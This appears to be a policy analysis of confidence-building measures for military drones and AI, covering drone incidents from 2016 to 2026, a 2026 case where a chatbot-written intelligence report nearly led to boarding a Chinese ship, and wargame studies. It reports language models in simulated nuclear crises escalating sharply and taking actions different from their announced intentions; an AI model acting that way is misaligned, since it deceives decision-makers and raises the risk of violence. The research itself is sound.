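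On 21 September 2026 a mine exploded in the DMZ and injured South Korean soldiers, three according to The Korea Times' *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute* (2026) and two according to the JoongAng Daily. South Korea's military and the UN Command concluded that the mine was North Korean. Pyongyang called the incident a fabrication. The day after his military formally blamed the North and demanded an apology, Lee gave a speech in which he spoke only of an "unfortunate accident" and kept his offer of talks open. Molander's model supports this kind of forgiveness, but Lee had no partner to restore cooperation with, since the North was neither answering calls nor admitting an error.

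Seoul formally proposed military talks on 23 October 2026 to agree on the position of the line, reopen the telephone lines and prevent accidental clashes. The North had not answered a similar offer in November 2025. Two days before the 2026 proposal, Kim Jong Un's sister had issued a statement in his name that the border should be permanent and never crossed, and an adviser to the North's defence ministry had said that its army knew better than anyone where the border was.

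## Proposals to extend these measures to military AI, 2019–2025

The 2018 agreement between the two Koreas set how far drones had to stay from the border, but it did not distinguish between drones controlled by an operator and drones that steer themselves. Around 2019 researchers, many of them American, began to ask whether CBMs could deal with that difference. Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania did so in a paper for Georgetown University in December 2019, as did Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney in the journal *Orbis* in 2020. Some Chinese officers were interested too, and in February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, argued for US-Chinese CBMs that would include military AI, citing the 1972 naval agreement as an example.

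### What software changes

Cold War captains could guess a good deal about one another because, despite their different training, each knew that the other had a crew to protect and superiors to answer to. The rules inside an autonomous system are lines of code or, if engineers trained it on data, a very large set of numbers, and the crew of a passing ship cannot inspect them. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, points out that even the developers often cannot explain how such a system reached a particular output.

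Software can also change faster than training. A navy that wants its captains to behave differently has to issue orders and retrain them, whereas an update can alter a whole fleet of drones overnight without changing how they look. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of future behaviour. If a neighbour's drones have kept to the rules in 300 consecutive encounters, an observer can be about 95% confident that they break the rules less than once in 100 encounters. At ten encounters a month, collecting that record takes two and a half years. If the neighbour updates the software every six months, the observer sees at most 60 encounters with each version, which at the same confidence level can rule out only breach rates above about 5%.

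Software updates also let a navy that accepts a complaint correct every vehicle at once, whereas the Soviet admiral who admitted his pilot's violation in the 1980s could punish only that pilot.

A crew that sees a foreign drone swerve towards it has to work out whether the drone's navigation failed, an officer ordered the manoeuvre, or the software worked as designed but did something no commander would have wanted. Horowitz and Paul Scharre examine the third possibility in *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argue that a sailor can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while a machine follows its programming even where that no longer makes sense. They concede that governments have never been certain that a rival's forces were acting on orders.

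A government may also be unable to recall an autonomous system, since one reason to make a vehicle autonomous is to let it keep operating after it loses its radio link. In May 2025, Indian and Pakistani generals agreed by hotline to stop firing within 85 minutes. An armed drone out of contact might not have received the order in time, and if it had then fired, the other side would have had to decide whether that was a breach.

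### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that builds on the 1972 naval agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other states' forces. It could also include notice of deployments in disputed areas and consultations between the militaries, perhaps with a hotline for incidents in progress. It would not have to be a treaty, but states would probably need to write it down so that everyone knew what to expect.

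Ideally, a state would harm itself by breaking the rules. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end. For autonomous systems, the two authors suggest that a state could announce that its vehicles will fire only if fired upon. If every state did the same and kept its word, no vehicle would fire first.

Their main argument for rules of this kind is that other states can observe a drone's behaviour but cannot inspect its code. A ban on certain kinds of software would be very hard to verify, but a foreign crew can see whether a drone keeps its distance.

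In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, assessed how far this argument applies. The table gives the main items from his lists.

| Other states can often check | Other states cannot readily check |
|---|---|
| The position, speed and height of a vehicle they can see | Whether a person or software is steering it |
| Whether it follows agreed rules in routine encounters | How it will respond to an attack or a very close approach |
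| Its markings, lights and broadcasts | Which state controls it, or whether a contractor operates it |
| Whether some vehicles carry weapons, and of what type | Whether a vehicle carries nuclear weapons |
| | How many vehicles its owner has sent to an area |

The lists weaken the case for a promise to shoot second, because rivals could test such a promise only by attacking. They also show a limit of the argument from behaviour, since observers can record that a drone broke a rule but cannot see why. The owner has to explain, and may not know either. A drone's stored data could support a better explanation than a pilot's memory, but sharing it might reveal how the software works.

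Rules that rivals know in advance also invite probing. Shugart notes that a state may deliberately provoke another's uncrewed vehicle to learn how it reacts. If the rules require drones always to give way, a few trawlers could push them out of a disputed area without breaking any rules. Schelling's argument for being occasionally unreasonable applies here, but a navy that programmed its drones to respond unpredictably would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

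Horowitz and Scharre admit that the agreements of 1998 and 2014 did not end dangerous encounters between American and Chinese forces. They also warn that states abandon rules that put their weapons at a disadvantage. Before the First World War, the rules for attacking merchant shipping assumed that warships could stop and search their targets. A submarine that surfaced to do this risked destruction, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. Governments have not taken up the proposal for autonomous systems, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, written after November 2024, still recommended it.

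### Marking autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that armed forces mark their vehicles with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous they are. Pilots already signal in a similar way when they tip a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath. The opponent can then see that the aircraft is armed, but could not confirm from a light that a vehicle is autonomous.

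The two authors recognise that marking would work only if states had strong reasons to be honest and few to deceive. Those reasons could easily be missing. Every navy would want to put the light on all its vessels if captains gave self-steering vessels a wider berth, and no navy would use it if captains treated such vessels as safe targets for harassment.

"Level of autonomy" is also a vague term, and the level can change during a mission, for instance when a remotely piloted drone loses its link and its software takes over. Horowitz and Scharre point out that operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, which led to accidents. A foreign crew would probably understand those systems less well, and a signal that people trust but misread could be more dangerous than no signal.

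### Areas closed to autonomous systems

States could instead agree to a deployment limit that keeps autonomous systems out of certain areas. Horowitz and Scharre mention demilitarised zones, airspace near civilian air routes, places where territorial claims overlap, and other countries' exclusive economic zones. Outsiders cannot tell whether a person or software is steering a drone, so the rule would be easier to enforce if it covered all uncrewed vehicles. Even then, observers could prove a violation by detecting a drone but could not confirm compliance, because many drones are small or hard to detect.

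Horowitz and Scharre expect states to have trouble agreeing on a map of closed areas, because the riskiest places are those where states dispute each other's claims. If the United States kept its autonomous vessels out of China's exclusive economic zone, for example, it would appear to concede part of Beijing's case against military surveys there. They therefore think closed areas are most promising where both sides accept that a dispute exists and already have arrangements to keep their forces apart. The buffer zones between India and China in Ladakh meet both conditions, but few other places do.

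Such a limit would also weigh more heavily on whichever side relied more on drones there, as Korea's no-fly zones did on the South.

### Openness about testing

Militaries may cut tests short because each fears that a rival will field a new system first. To reduce that pressure, Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states publish how they test military AI without giving results for particular weapons. The United States similarly promotes legal reviews of new weapons without releasing the reviews themselves. States could also develop common testing standards or fund joint civilian research on AI safety, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to dock their spacecraft in 1975.

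The drawback of these measures is that a rival that learned to test its systems properly would have better weapons as well as fewer accidents. Horowitz and Scharre do not settle which effect matters more, and the answer depends largely on how likely war is. A rival's faulty drones are dangerous even in peacetime, but reliable ones do most of their damage in war, so a government that expects to fight soon may prefer its opponent's drones to fail. States could limit the exchange to tests of collision avoidance, although the same sensors may also help a drone find targets.

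States are also unlikely to be equally open. The two authors think democracies are more likely to keep the agreements they sign, partly because their bureaucracies check compliance. A democracy that held back under a code of conduct would be vulnerable if its rival cheated, and the authors expect this worry to lead to looser codes.

### Amending the US-China rules

Instead of designing a new agreement, Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, would amend the rules that Washington and Beijing already have. He finds several gaps in them:

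- The 2014 memorandum appears to leave out uncrewed warships. It relies on the law of the sea for its definition, which requires a warship to have a crew under military discipline.
- The memorandum discourages shining lasers at people, but has no guidance on blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its control link.
- Its radio procedures use frequencies that an uncrewed vehicle may not be able to use.
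- The 2015 annex on air encounters is ambiguous about how uncrewed aircraft should avoid collisions.
- The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea also excludes uncrewed vessels, and the general collision rules assume that a ship has a master on board.

The 1972 naval agreement has a similar gap. According to Shugart, the Russian pilots who dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023 would have violated the agreement if the aircraft had carried a crew.

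He offers three ways to close the gaps. The United States could declare that it will apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed vehicles, ideally together with allies and partners. It could agree with China on a short addition that extends the rules to both countries' vehicles. Or the two countries could negotiate a fuller set of measures, including working radio frequencies, restraint in blinding or jamming each other's vehicles, and a signal that a vehicle is no longer under control.

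The signal for lost control is the most useful of these ideas, because it would tell nearby crews that a fault had caused a strange manoeuvre. But a vehicle that has lost contact may be unable to send it, and a state could send it falsely to excuse a spying mission. In 2023 the United States did not believe China's explanation that its balloon had blown off course. One possible safeguard is to let the other side disable or recover any vehicle whose owner declares it out of control, so that a state that sent the signal falsely could lose its drone.

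Shugart's fuller measures would also create zones where uncrewed vehicles must be unarmed. He doubts that either side would accept permanent zones, and suggests instead that one or both militaries announce zones when tension rises. This avoids drawing a map in advance, but if only one side announced a zone in disputed waters, the other could take it as a claim to control those waters.

He would also ban nuclear weapons from uncrewed vehicles, as Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 along with a pledge of human control over launch decisions. They thought the ban would be easier to agree on because, as far as they knew, nobody had deployed nuclear weapons on recoverable uncrewed craft. Compliance would be much harder to check, since outsiders cannot see what a vehicle carries and the Pentagon's policy is not to discuss which ships or aircraft carry nuclear weapons.

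Shugart's plan would let either side exempt its uncrewed vehicles from everything except the nuclear ban, at any time and for as long as it needed. This would make the agreement easier to sign but also easier to suspend. The exemption has no end date, a defect it shares with South Korea's suspension in 2023. But a state that used the exemption openly would warn its rival, much as a missing exercise notice was supposed to do in Europe.

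### A simulated crisis in 2030

CNAS tested a draft of Shugart's proposals at a workshop in Washington in 2023. Founders Pledge helped pay for the work, and its *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* lists American officials and officers, diplomatic specialists, academics and staff of AI companies among the participants. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution ran the crisis exercise.

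The scenario was set in 2030. China was holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed vehicles in the air and at sea. The organisers gave each group of participants different assumptions about which CBMs were in place before the crisis, and each group worked out how events might unfold.

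Shugart's main finding from the exercises is that CBMs may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis. Uncrewed vehicles could help to keep such a crisis stable, because a government can show resolve by harassing or destroying a machine without killing anyone. He calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. Both sides might then set aside rules that protect drones, to keep the option of attacking them.

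If this is right, strict protection for drones could make a crisis worse by leaving crewed ships and aircraft as the only targets for a forceful signal. Attacking a drone as a limited step is also risky, because both governments must regard the drone as a minor loss and the attacker must be certain that nobody is on board. It might therefore be more useful to mark whether a vehicle carries people than how autonomous it is.

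The participants nevertheless concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused or broke them, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Shugart told the publication that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its vehicles that way anyway. Fewer unpredictable vehicles should also mean fewer accidents, even if only one side follows the rules. He acknowledges elsewhere that a declaration by Washington alone might make Beijing more suspicious.

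These results are evidence of what informed people expect, not of what commanders would do. A short exercise cannot separate the effect of the measures from the effect of who was in each group. The exercise also did not test Shugart's claim that the rules could prevent a crisis, because it began with one under way.

### Companies and diplomats join the discussion

The company OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop that dealt with a different technology. Its proceedings, which Sarah Shoker and colleagues published in August 2023, concern foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Participants identified six kinds of measure:

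- crisis hotlines
- the sharing of information about incidents
- published descriptions of what a model can and cannot do
- labels or hidden marks that identify AI-generated material
- joint exercises and joint attempts to find a model's weaknesses
- shared datasets and tests

Companies develop most of these models, so they could carry out several of the measures without waiting for governments. But a company cannot promise how an army will use its model.

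Some of the workshop's proposals could help with decision aids, which rules of conduct do not cover because foreign crews cannot observe them in use. Labels on AI-generated images could help an intelligence officer reject a fake, and shared reports of failures could warn other users of the same model. Both measures are voluntary, however, and someone who wants to deceive an enemy will not label a fake image.

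UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, began its project on confidence-building measures for military AI with the 2022 paper by Puscas and published a survey of the risks in 2023. At the end of May 2024 it brought together diplomats from every UN regional group to discuss ten suggestions. According to Puscas, these ranged from publishing national AI strategies to holding regular military talks about situations that might escalate. They also included a code of conduct for autonomous weapons.

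Some participants objected that AI has no clear definition and is not a single technology. Others replied that states had developed CBMs for outer space without defining a space weapon. Romansky also blames part of the deadlock in international talks on unproductive debates about definitions. The problem is smaller for rules about conduct, since a rule about safe distances, for example, needs no definition of AI. The CNAS project covered all uncrewed vehicles, autonomous or not, partly because outsiders cannot tell the difference. Rules for decision aids cannot avoid the problem this way, because the software is the only thing they could define.

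Governments also disagree about the purpose of CBMs. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the Non-Aligned Movement and others insist that such measures must not replace a binding treaty, while Russia and Turkey support them without that condition. Delegates at the 2024 workshop suggested reporting incidents, or signalling when a system behaves unexpectedly. Puscas sees a reason for caution in the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members are supposed to submit yearly forms about relevant activities. Many submit them irregularly or not at all. Some lack trained staff, but she describes unwillingness as the bigger problem. Mistakes caused by poor coordination can also look like concealment. Reports of AI incidents would face the same difficulties, and each would also reveal a weakness to rivals.

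### Adapting the Vienna Document

In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) expects that states will not open their software to inspection. A government is unlikely to admit a military system's flaws to an adversary, and experts are unsure how to test such systems reliably. Miotto therefore wants CBMs to focus on the equipment that carries the software and on where states deploy it.

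Miotto gives the example of a surveillance drone with AI navigation that a state sends to patrol its border. The neighbours may care less about how well the software works than about why the drone is there and whether it signals a change in military posture. The Vienna Document has procedures for questions like these, including exchanges of information on budgets, planned weapons and doctrine. Miotto thinks states could voluntarily copy them for military AI without amending the document, since he considers an amendment unlikely while the war in Ukraine continues. He finds some encouragement in the 16 voluntary measures on cyber security that the OSCE states adopted between 2013 and 2016. Research on such measures suggests that even unfriendly states may exchange information on doctrine, although they are unlikely to let one another observe cyber exercises.

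The proposal would probably work better for budgets and doctrine than for the parts of the document that depend on counting. Notification depends on the number of troops and tanks, so an army could exercise with thousands of drones and only a few hundred operators without having to notify anyone. The requirement to demonstrate new types of equipment would not help either, because a tank with new targeting software is still the same type of tank. New thresholds based on the number of uncrewed vehicles would run into the problem Shugart identified, that outsiders cannot reliably count them.

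Miotto's approach is also limited to the kinds of equipment the Vienna Document already covers, so it omits warships and the systems that control nuclear weapons. It would need the cooperation of Russia, which stopped supplying its Vienna Document data in 2023. Miotto hopes that governments outside Europe will borrow the idea. The United States and China could add AI-equipped deployments to their 2014 memorandum on notifying major military activities, and because it sets no threshold, they would not first have to agree on a number.

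## Incidents with drones and AI-produced intelligence, 2016–2026

States have been seizing, shooting down and colliding with each other's drones for years. These cases offer some evidence on Shugart's suggestion that drones could steady a crisis, and on whether machines make incidents more frequent, harder to interpret or less likely to escalate. In the four drone cases below, nobody has reported that AI made an important decision. People steered the drones or programmed their routes, so the cases mainly show how governments react when no crew is at risk. AI was central to a fifth incident, in spring 2026, which involved a chatbot and a cargo ship.

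### A glider off the Philippines, 2016

On 15 December 2016 the *Bowditch*, an unarmed US Navy survey ship, was recovering two underwater gliders about 90 kilometres north-west of Subic Bay. A Chinese naval ship that had been following the *Bowditch* lowered a boat and took one of them. The Americans radioed to ask for it back. According to the Pentagon, the Chinese crew acknowledged the message and sailed away. Washington protested through diplomats, and the two militaries were soon in contact. China's defence ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect shipping, and complained that the Americans were publicly dramatising the matter. On 20 December a Chinese ship handed the glider to an American destroyer near where it had been taken.

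China returned the glider in five days, whereas it had held the EP-3's crew for eleven in 2001. The glider was a commercial model that measured salinity and temperature, so keeping it would have gained Beijing little. The 2014 rules did not help because they covered how ships should approach each other and had no clause on picking up another navy's equipment.

### A surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, 2019

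On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4, a large surveillance drone. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, and the United States said it was 34 kilometres from the coast. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off that night. He said a general had told him that about 150 people would die, and that this was disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States imposed new sanctions within days and, according to American press reports, attacked Iranian military computers.

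Trump had already told reporters that a person on board the drone would have made "a big difference". The Iranian commander Amir Ali Hajizadeh said an American patrol aircraft with 35 people in it had been flying nearby and that his forces chose not to fire at it. Nobody has confirmed that number, but his statement suggests that Iran also distinguished between shooting down a drone and shooting down an aircraft with a crew.

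No CBM contributed to this outcome. The two countries have had no diplomatic relations since 1980, and Iranian commanders publicly rejected a naval hotline in 2011. The two governments could pass messages through Switzerland, which represents American interests in Tehran. Iranian officials told Reuters that Oman had also delivered a warning from Trump, but spokesmen for both governments denied it.

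### A collision over the Black Sea, 2023

On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters harassed an American MQ-9 drone over international waters for more than half an hour. They dumped fuel on it before one hit its propeller, so the operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control after a sharp turn. It also said the drone had been flying with its transponder off in an area Russia had closed because of the war in Ukraine.

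The next day, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke to his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, for the first time since October. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also spoke to his Russian counterpart. The calls let both sides signal that they did not want a fight, but did not settle what had happened. Shoigu blamed American flights near Crimea.

The drone's own camera did more to establish the facts. On 16 March the Pentagon released a video in which a fighter closes in while spraying fuel and the picture cuts out. When the picture returns, one of the drone's propeller blades is bent. After the EP-3 collision, each government had only its own pilots' word to offer the public. A drone's recording can clarify what happened, but this one could not show whether the pilot meant to make contact. He probably did not, since he could have lost his own aircraft.

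Russia's defence ministry put the pilots forward for decorations. Later that month CNN reported that American drones had begun flying further south, away from Crimea. If so, harassing a drone had won Moscow some of the distance it wanted, and Moscow had lost only the argument over the incident.

### Drones over Poland, 2025

During a Russian attack on Ukraine on the night of 9 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down several of them, the first time in the war that NATO aircraft had done so over the alliance's territory. Warsaw's main airport closed for several hours. Many of the drones were cheap decoys without warheads. Polish media later reported that a missile from a Polish fighter had caused the worst damage to a house.

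Moscow said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland and offered to consult the Polish defence ministry. Trump suggested that the intrusion could have been a mistake, which the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, flatly rejected. The number of drones seems to support Tusk, because twenty separate navigation failures in one night would be very unlikely, but Ukrainian jamming or an error in one planned route can send a whole group of drones astray together. Many simultaneous violations are therefore weaker evidence of intent with drones than with crewed aircraft, whose pilots mostly make mistakes one at a time.

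Poland summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires and called for formal consultations within NATO, which sent more aircraft to its eastern members. The most useful message came from the military of Belarus, Russia's ally, which warned the Poles during the night that stray drones were heading their way. General Wiesław Kukuła, the chief of the Polish general staff, acknowledged that this had helped. Poland was about to close its border with Belarus because of *Zapad-2025*, so the warning is slight evidence that such contacts can work even when relations are poor.

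### Whether a lost drone provokes less

In wargames described in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the American political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had separate groups of national security professionals play the same crisis. In some games an adversary shot down a drone, and in others it shot down a crewed aircraft. Players who lost a drone retaliated less, and some did not retaliate with force, while those who lost a crew were readier to strike the forces responsible. Players were also more willing to send a drone than a crewed aircraft into dangerous airspace.

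The groups faced crises that were identical except for whether the aircraft had a crew, so it is hard to attribute the difference in their choices to anything else. Real incidents don't allow such a clean comparison, because governments send drones where they would not risk pilots. But each team makes only one decision, so a room full of officers yields only a few independent results, and the players do not have to face voters. Trump, who did have to face voters, reacted to the downing of the RQ-4 much as the players had.

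Lin-Greenberg argues in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that drones lead states to take on more operations and confrontations, but at lower levels of violence. The first effect can offset the second. If losing a drone is a tenth as likely to start a fight as losing a crew, ten times as many incidents cancel the benefit. Events in Yemen fit his argument. The Associated Press reported that Houthi forces shot down seven American MQ-9s in under six weeks in the spring of 2025. The United States was already bombing the Houthis, so it was not deciding whether to go to war, but a government would be much less likely to tolerate the loss of seven crews.

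Molander's model of forgiveness helps show when the additional probing becomes a problem. Its limit of forgiving one breach in three assumes that a rival gains 2 points from a breach and loses 3 from retaliation. If both sides lose only machines, and the rival therefore loses 2.5 points from retaliation, the limit falls to one in five because a weaker penalty has to be imposed more often. But if the rival also gains only 1 point from the breach, the limit rises to three in five.

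The worry about probing therefore depends on whether a rival gains less from attacking a machine than from endangering a crew. China had almost nothing to gain from keeping the glider. In the Black Sea, Russia gained roughly what it would have gained by driving off a crewed aircraft, at much less risk, and in such cases failing to respond to a drone loss is likely to lead to more losses. A state can destroy a drone in return, but the United States had no Russian drone over American waters to shoot at. It could also have kept flying the old route.

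Neither the wargames nor the cases provide much evidence about how governments respond to a long series of losses. A government that ignores its first lost drone may not ignore its twentieth, particularly if its domestic opponents are tracking the losses. The safety of these incidents also depends on the aircraft having no crew and on nobody being killed on the ground. The drones that entered Poland came close to killing someone.

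### A false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN on an incident that spring, during the American war with Iran. Their four unnamed sources described a sequence that took place almost entirely inside the US military:

1. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, produced intelligence related to the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
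2. An analyst at Special Operations Command put questions about it to a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a report in the standard format, and circulated it.
4. Commanders prepared to board the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely, learned of the chatbot's part in it, decided that it had misidentified the cargo and called off the boarding.

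The second use of AI probably did as much harm as the first. Commanders know that a chatbot's answer may be wrong, but they are used to relying on reports in the official format. The familiar layout apparently made the analysis look like ordinary intelligence (Schuler 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

Nobody has confirmed the story on the record. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Some details rest on only two of the four sources. Two described an armed party preparing to board, and two others described aircraft already in the air, according to *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (Menon, 2026). The ship's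 name and the date are not public, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*.

One source called the intelligence "entirely false", but CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the analyst had used a commercial or a government chatbot. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that it is also not known whether the analyst noticed the error or which checks the report had passed.

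The largest unknown is what made officials recheck the report. If a required review caught the error, the safeguards worked, though late, but if one sceptical officer happened to question it, the next false report may get through. American officials said that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before an operation, according to Ynetnews, which makes the second possibility more plausible. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* cites a source who said similar errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

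The claim that the report "almost started a war" is a source's opinion. The Wall Street Journal had reported in December 2025 that American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized military goods bound from China to Iran, and no clash followed. A country at war may also claim a right to search neutral merchant ships for supplies to its enemy. A boarding would most likely have caused a severe diplomatic dispute, which could have become more serious if somebody had been shot.

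Human analysts were just as wrong about Chinese cargo in 1993, when Washington accused the container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks while the governments argued, until they agreed on an inspection in a Saudi port with American experts present. The inspectors found nothing. In that case the two governments had time to find a way of checking the claim. In 2026 the error apparently went from an analyst's screen to aircraft in the air without Beijing hearing of it.

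### Which measures could have applied

| Measure | What it could have done |
|---|---|
| Qingdao code and the 2014 rules of behaviour | Very little, since they deal with encounters between warships and military aircraft |
| Defense Telephone Link | An American officer could have asked about the cargo, but this would have revealed the surveillance, and Beijing could have declined the call |
| 1998 consultative agreement | A special meeting, after the event |
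| Ship-boarding agreements | The United States has these with states such as Panama and Liberia, and must ask them before it boards their ships. It has none with China |
| AI incident channel | Nothing, because the two governments announced it a week after CNN's story |

The existing measures help one government interpret what another has done. In this case China had done nothing and did not know it was under suspicion, so it had no reason to call. The United States stopped the boarding through a check of its own, and only a US rule could have stopped it sooner.

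A hotline would have mattered if the boarding had gone ahead. Washington would then have had to persuade Beijing that a chatbot had caused it, and a precedent from 1999 is discouraging. That May, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States explained that its analysts had used faulty maps while looking for a Yugoslav arms agency. Many Chinese officials did not believe that such a well-equipped military could make that mistake, and Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for several days. Beijing might find it even harder to accept an explanation that blames software, because it is easy to invent and only the Americans could inspect the logs.

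An agreement to ask the flag state before boarding a ship suspected of carrying weapons would deal with the problem more directly. It would work whether a person or a chatbot had made the mistake. But a guilty crew could use the warning to throw the cargo overboard, a risk that commanders who believed the spring 2026 report would have found hard to accept.

### How readily people trust the machine

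In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants first made their own judgement. Some then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

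People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task with nothing at stake. The results therefore do not show how often a trained analyst would make the same mistake, but they do suggest that the middle of a rapid rollout is a dangerous time.

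The US military seems to be at about that point. TechRadar reported that more than 1.3 million US military personnel used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in its first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. The average user entered roughly one to four prompts a week, enough to become comfortable with a chatbot but perhaps not enough to learn where it fails. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes the same pattern in institutions, which tend to overrate a new technology at first and may come to underrate it after it improves.

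Defense One (2026) covered two experiments from early 2026 that suggest why checking fails. Researchers at Wharton gave about 1,400 people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was secretly set to be right or wrong. Compared with people who worked alone, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. At those rates, an assistant improves the average result if it is right more than about 38% of the time. An organisation that judges the tool by its average will therefore adopt it, but will still be worse off in the rare case where the answer is wrong and aircraft are waiting for orders.

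In the other experiment, from Princeton, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted what the user already believed, which left people more confident and less likely to find the rule. People given random examples found it about five times as often. An analyst who already suspects a ship would face the same problem, although nobody has said what the analyst in the 2026 case believed beforehand.

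The speed of AI-assisted targeting adds to the pressure. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that American forces used the AI-assisted Maven system to help choose targets and struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If one target in every thousand was a mistake that reviewers missed, the campaign would still have included 13 of them. On its first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed over 170 people. The military preliminarily found that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a base and that staff had not adequately supervised the AI-generated target list. Officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. An outdated map can mislead people without any AI, as one did in Belgrade, but a system that draws up targets in minutes leaves less time to notice the error.

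In June, the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026) reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads the command, had urged care over using AI to deliver lethal force. In August he warned that adversaries with simple AI tools were undermining confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). This matters for hotlines because a government that doubts images and recordings will also doubt the evidence a rival sends to explain an accident. In the earlier calculation of how long an agreement lasts, the share of incidents that the two sides can explain mattered as much as any other factor.

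### Language models in crisis games

Experiments that cast language models as national leaders test for a different danger, that the software will recommend too much force. The early experiments are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 run eight simulated countries for 14 turns. All five models they tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models from that period with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models often agreed with the experts on broad choices but differed in how aggressive they were and how they argued.

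Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study with newer models in February 2026. He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model announced what it intended and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Over 21 games and 329 turns:

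- At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning a smaller one for the battlefield, in 20 games.
- In 16 games the models went on to threaten strategic nuclear attack, though they rarely carried one out.
- No model ever surrendered or gave its opponent what it wanted, even when it was losing badly.
- In 18 games an accident took an action further than the model had chosen.

Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) summarised this as chatbots almost always threatening nuclear use, which if anything understates it. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games but became far more aggressive as a known deadline approached.

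Payne's games are stronger evidence of how models play games than of how they would affect a real crisis. An explicit contest with a menu of nuclear options encourages players to use them, and the models may well have recognised the games as fiction. With only 21 games, the differences between the models are uncertain. No government is known to let a chatbot choose its nuclear policy, and the leaders who called off strikes in 2019 could weigh things that the games left out.

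The ship report points to a more immediate risk. The chatbot got a fact wrong, and the people who trusted that fact made a reasonable plan based on it. As far as anyone has said, the chatbot had no part in the decision to board and did not recommend force. Payne's design cannot detect this kind of failure, because the models in his games both judged the situation and chose the response. A closer test would give officers a stream of reports that included a few false ones produced by AI, vary whether the officers could see how each report was made, and measure how many false reports led to an operation.

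## What governments have agreed on military AI, 2023–2026

Between February 2023 and November 2026, governments made commitments on military AI at open conferences, at the United Nations and in meetings between American and Chinese leaders. None of those in the table is a treaty, and none has published terms that require a state to tell another when one of its AI systems has gone wrong. The Helsinki rule of 1975 was also voluntary, but it set a threshold, a deadline and a list of what a notice should contain.

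| Commitment | Who accepted it | Standing | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Voluntary | None |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 states by November 2024, without China or Russia | Voluntary | Publish "appropriate" information on measures taken |
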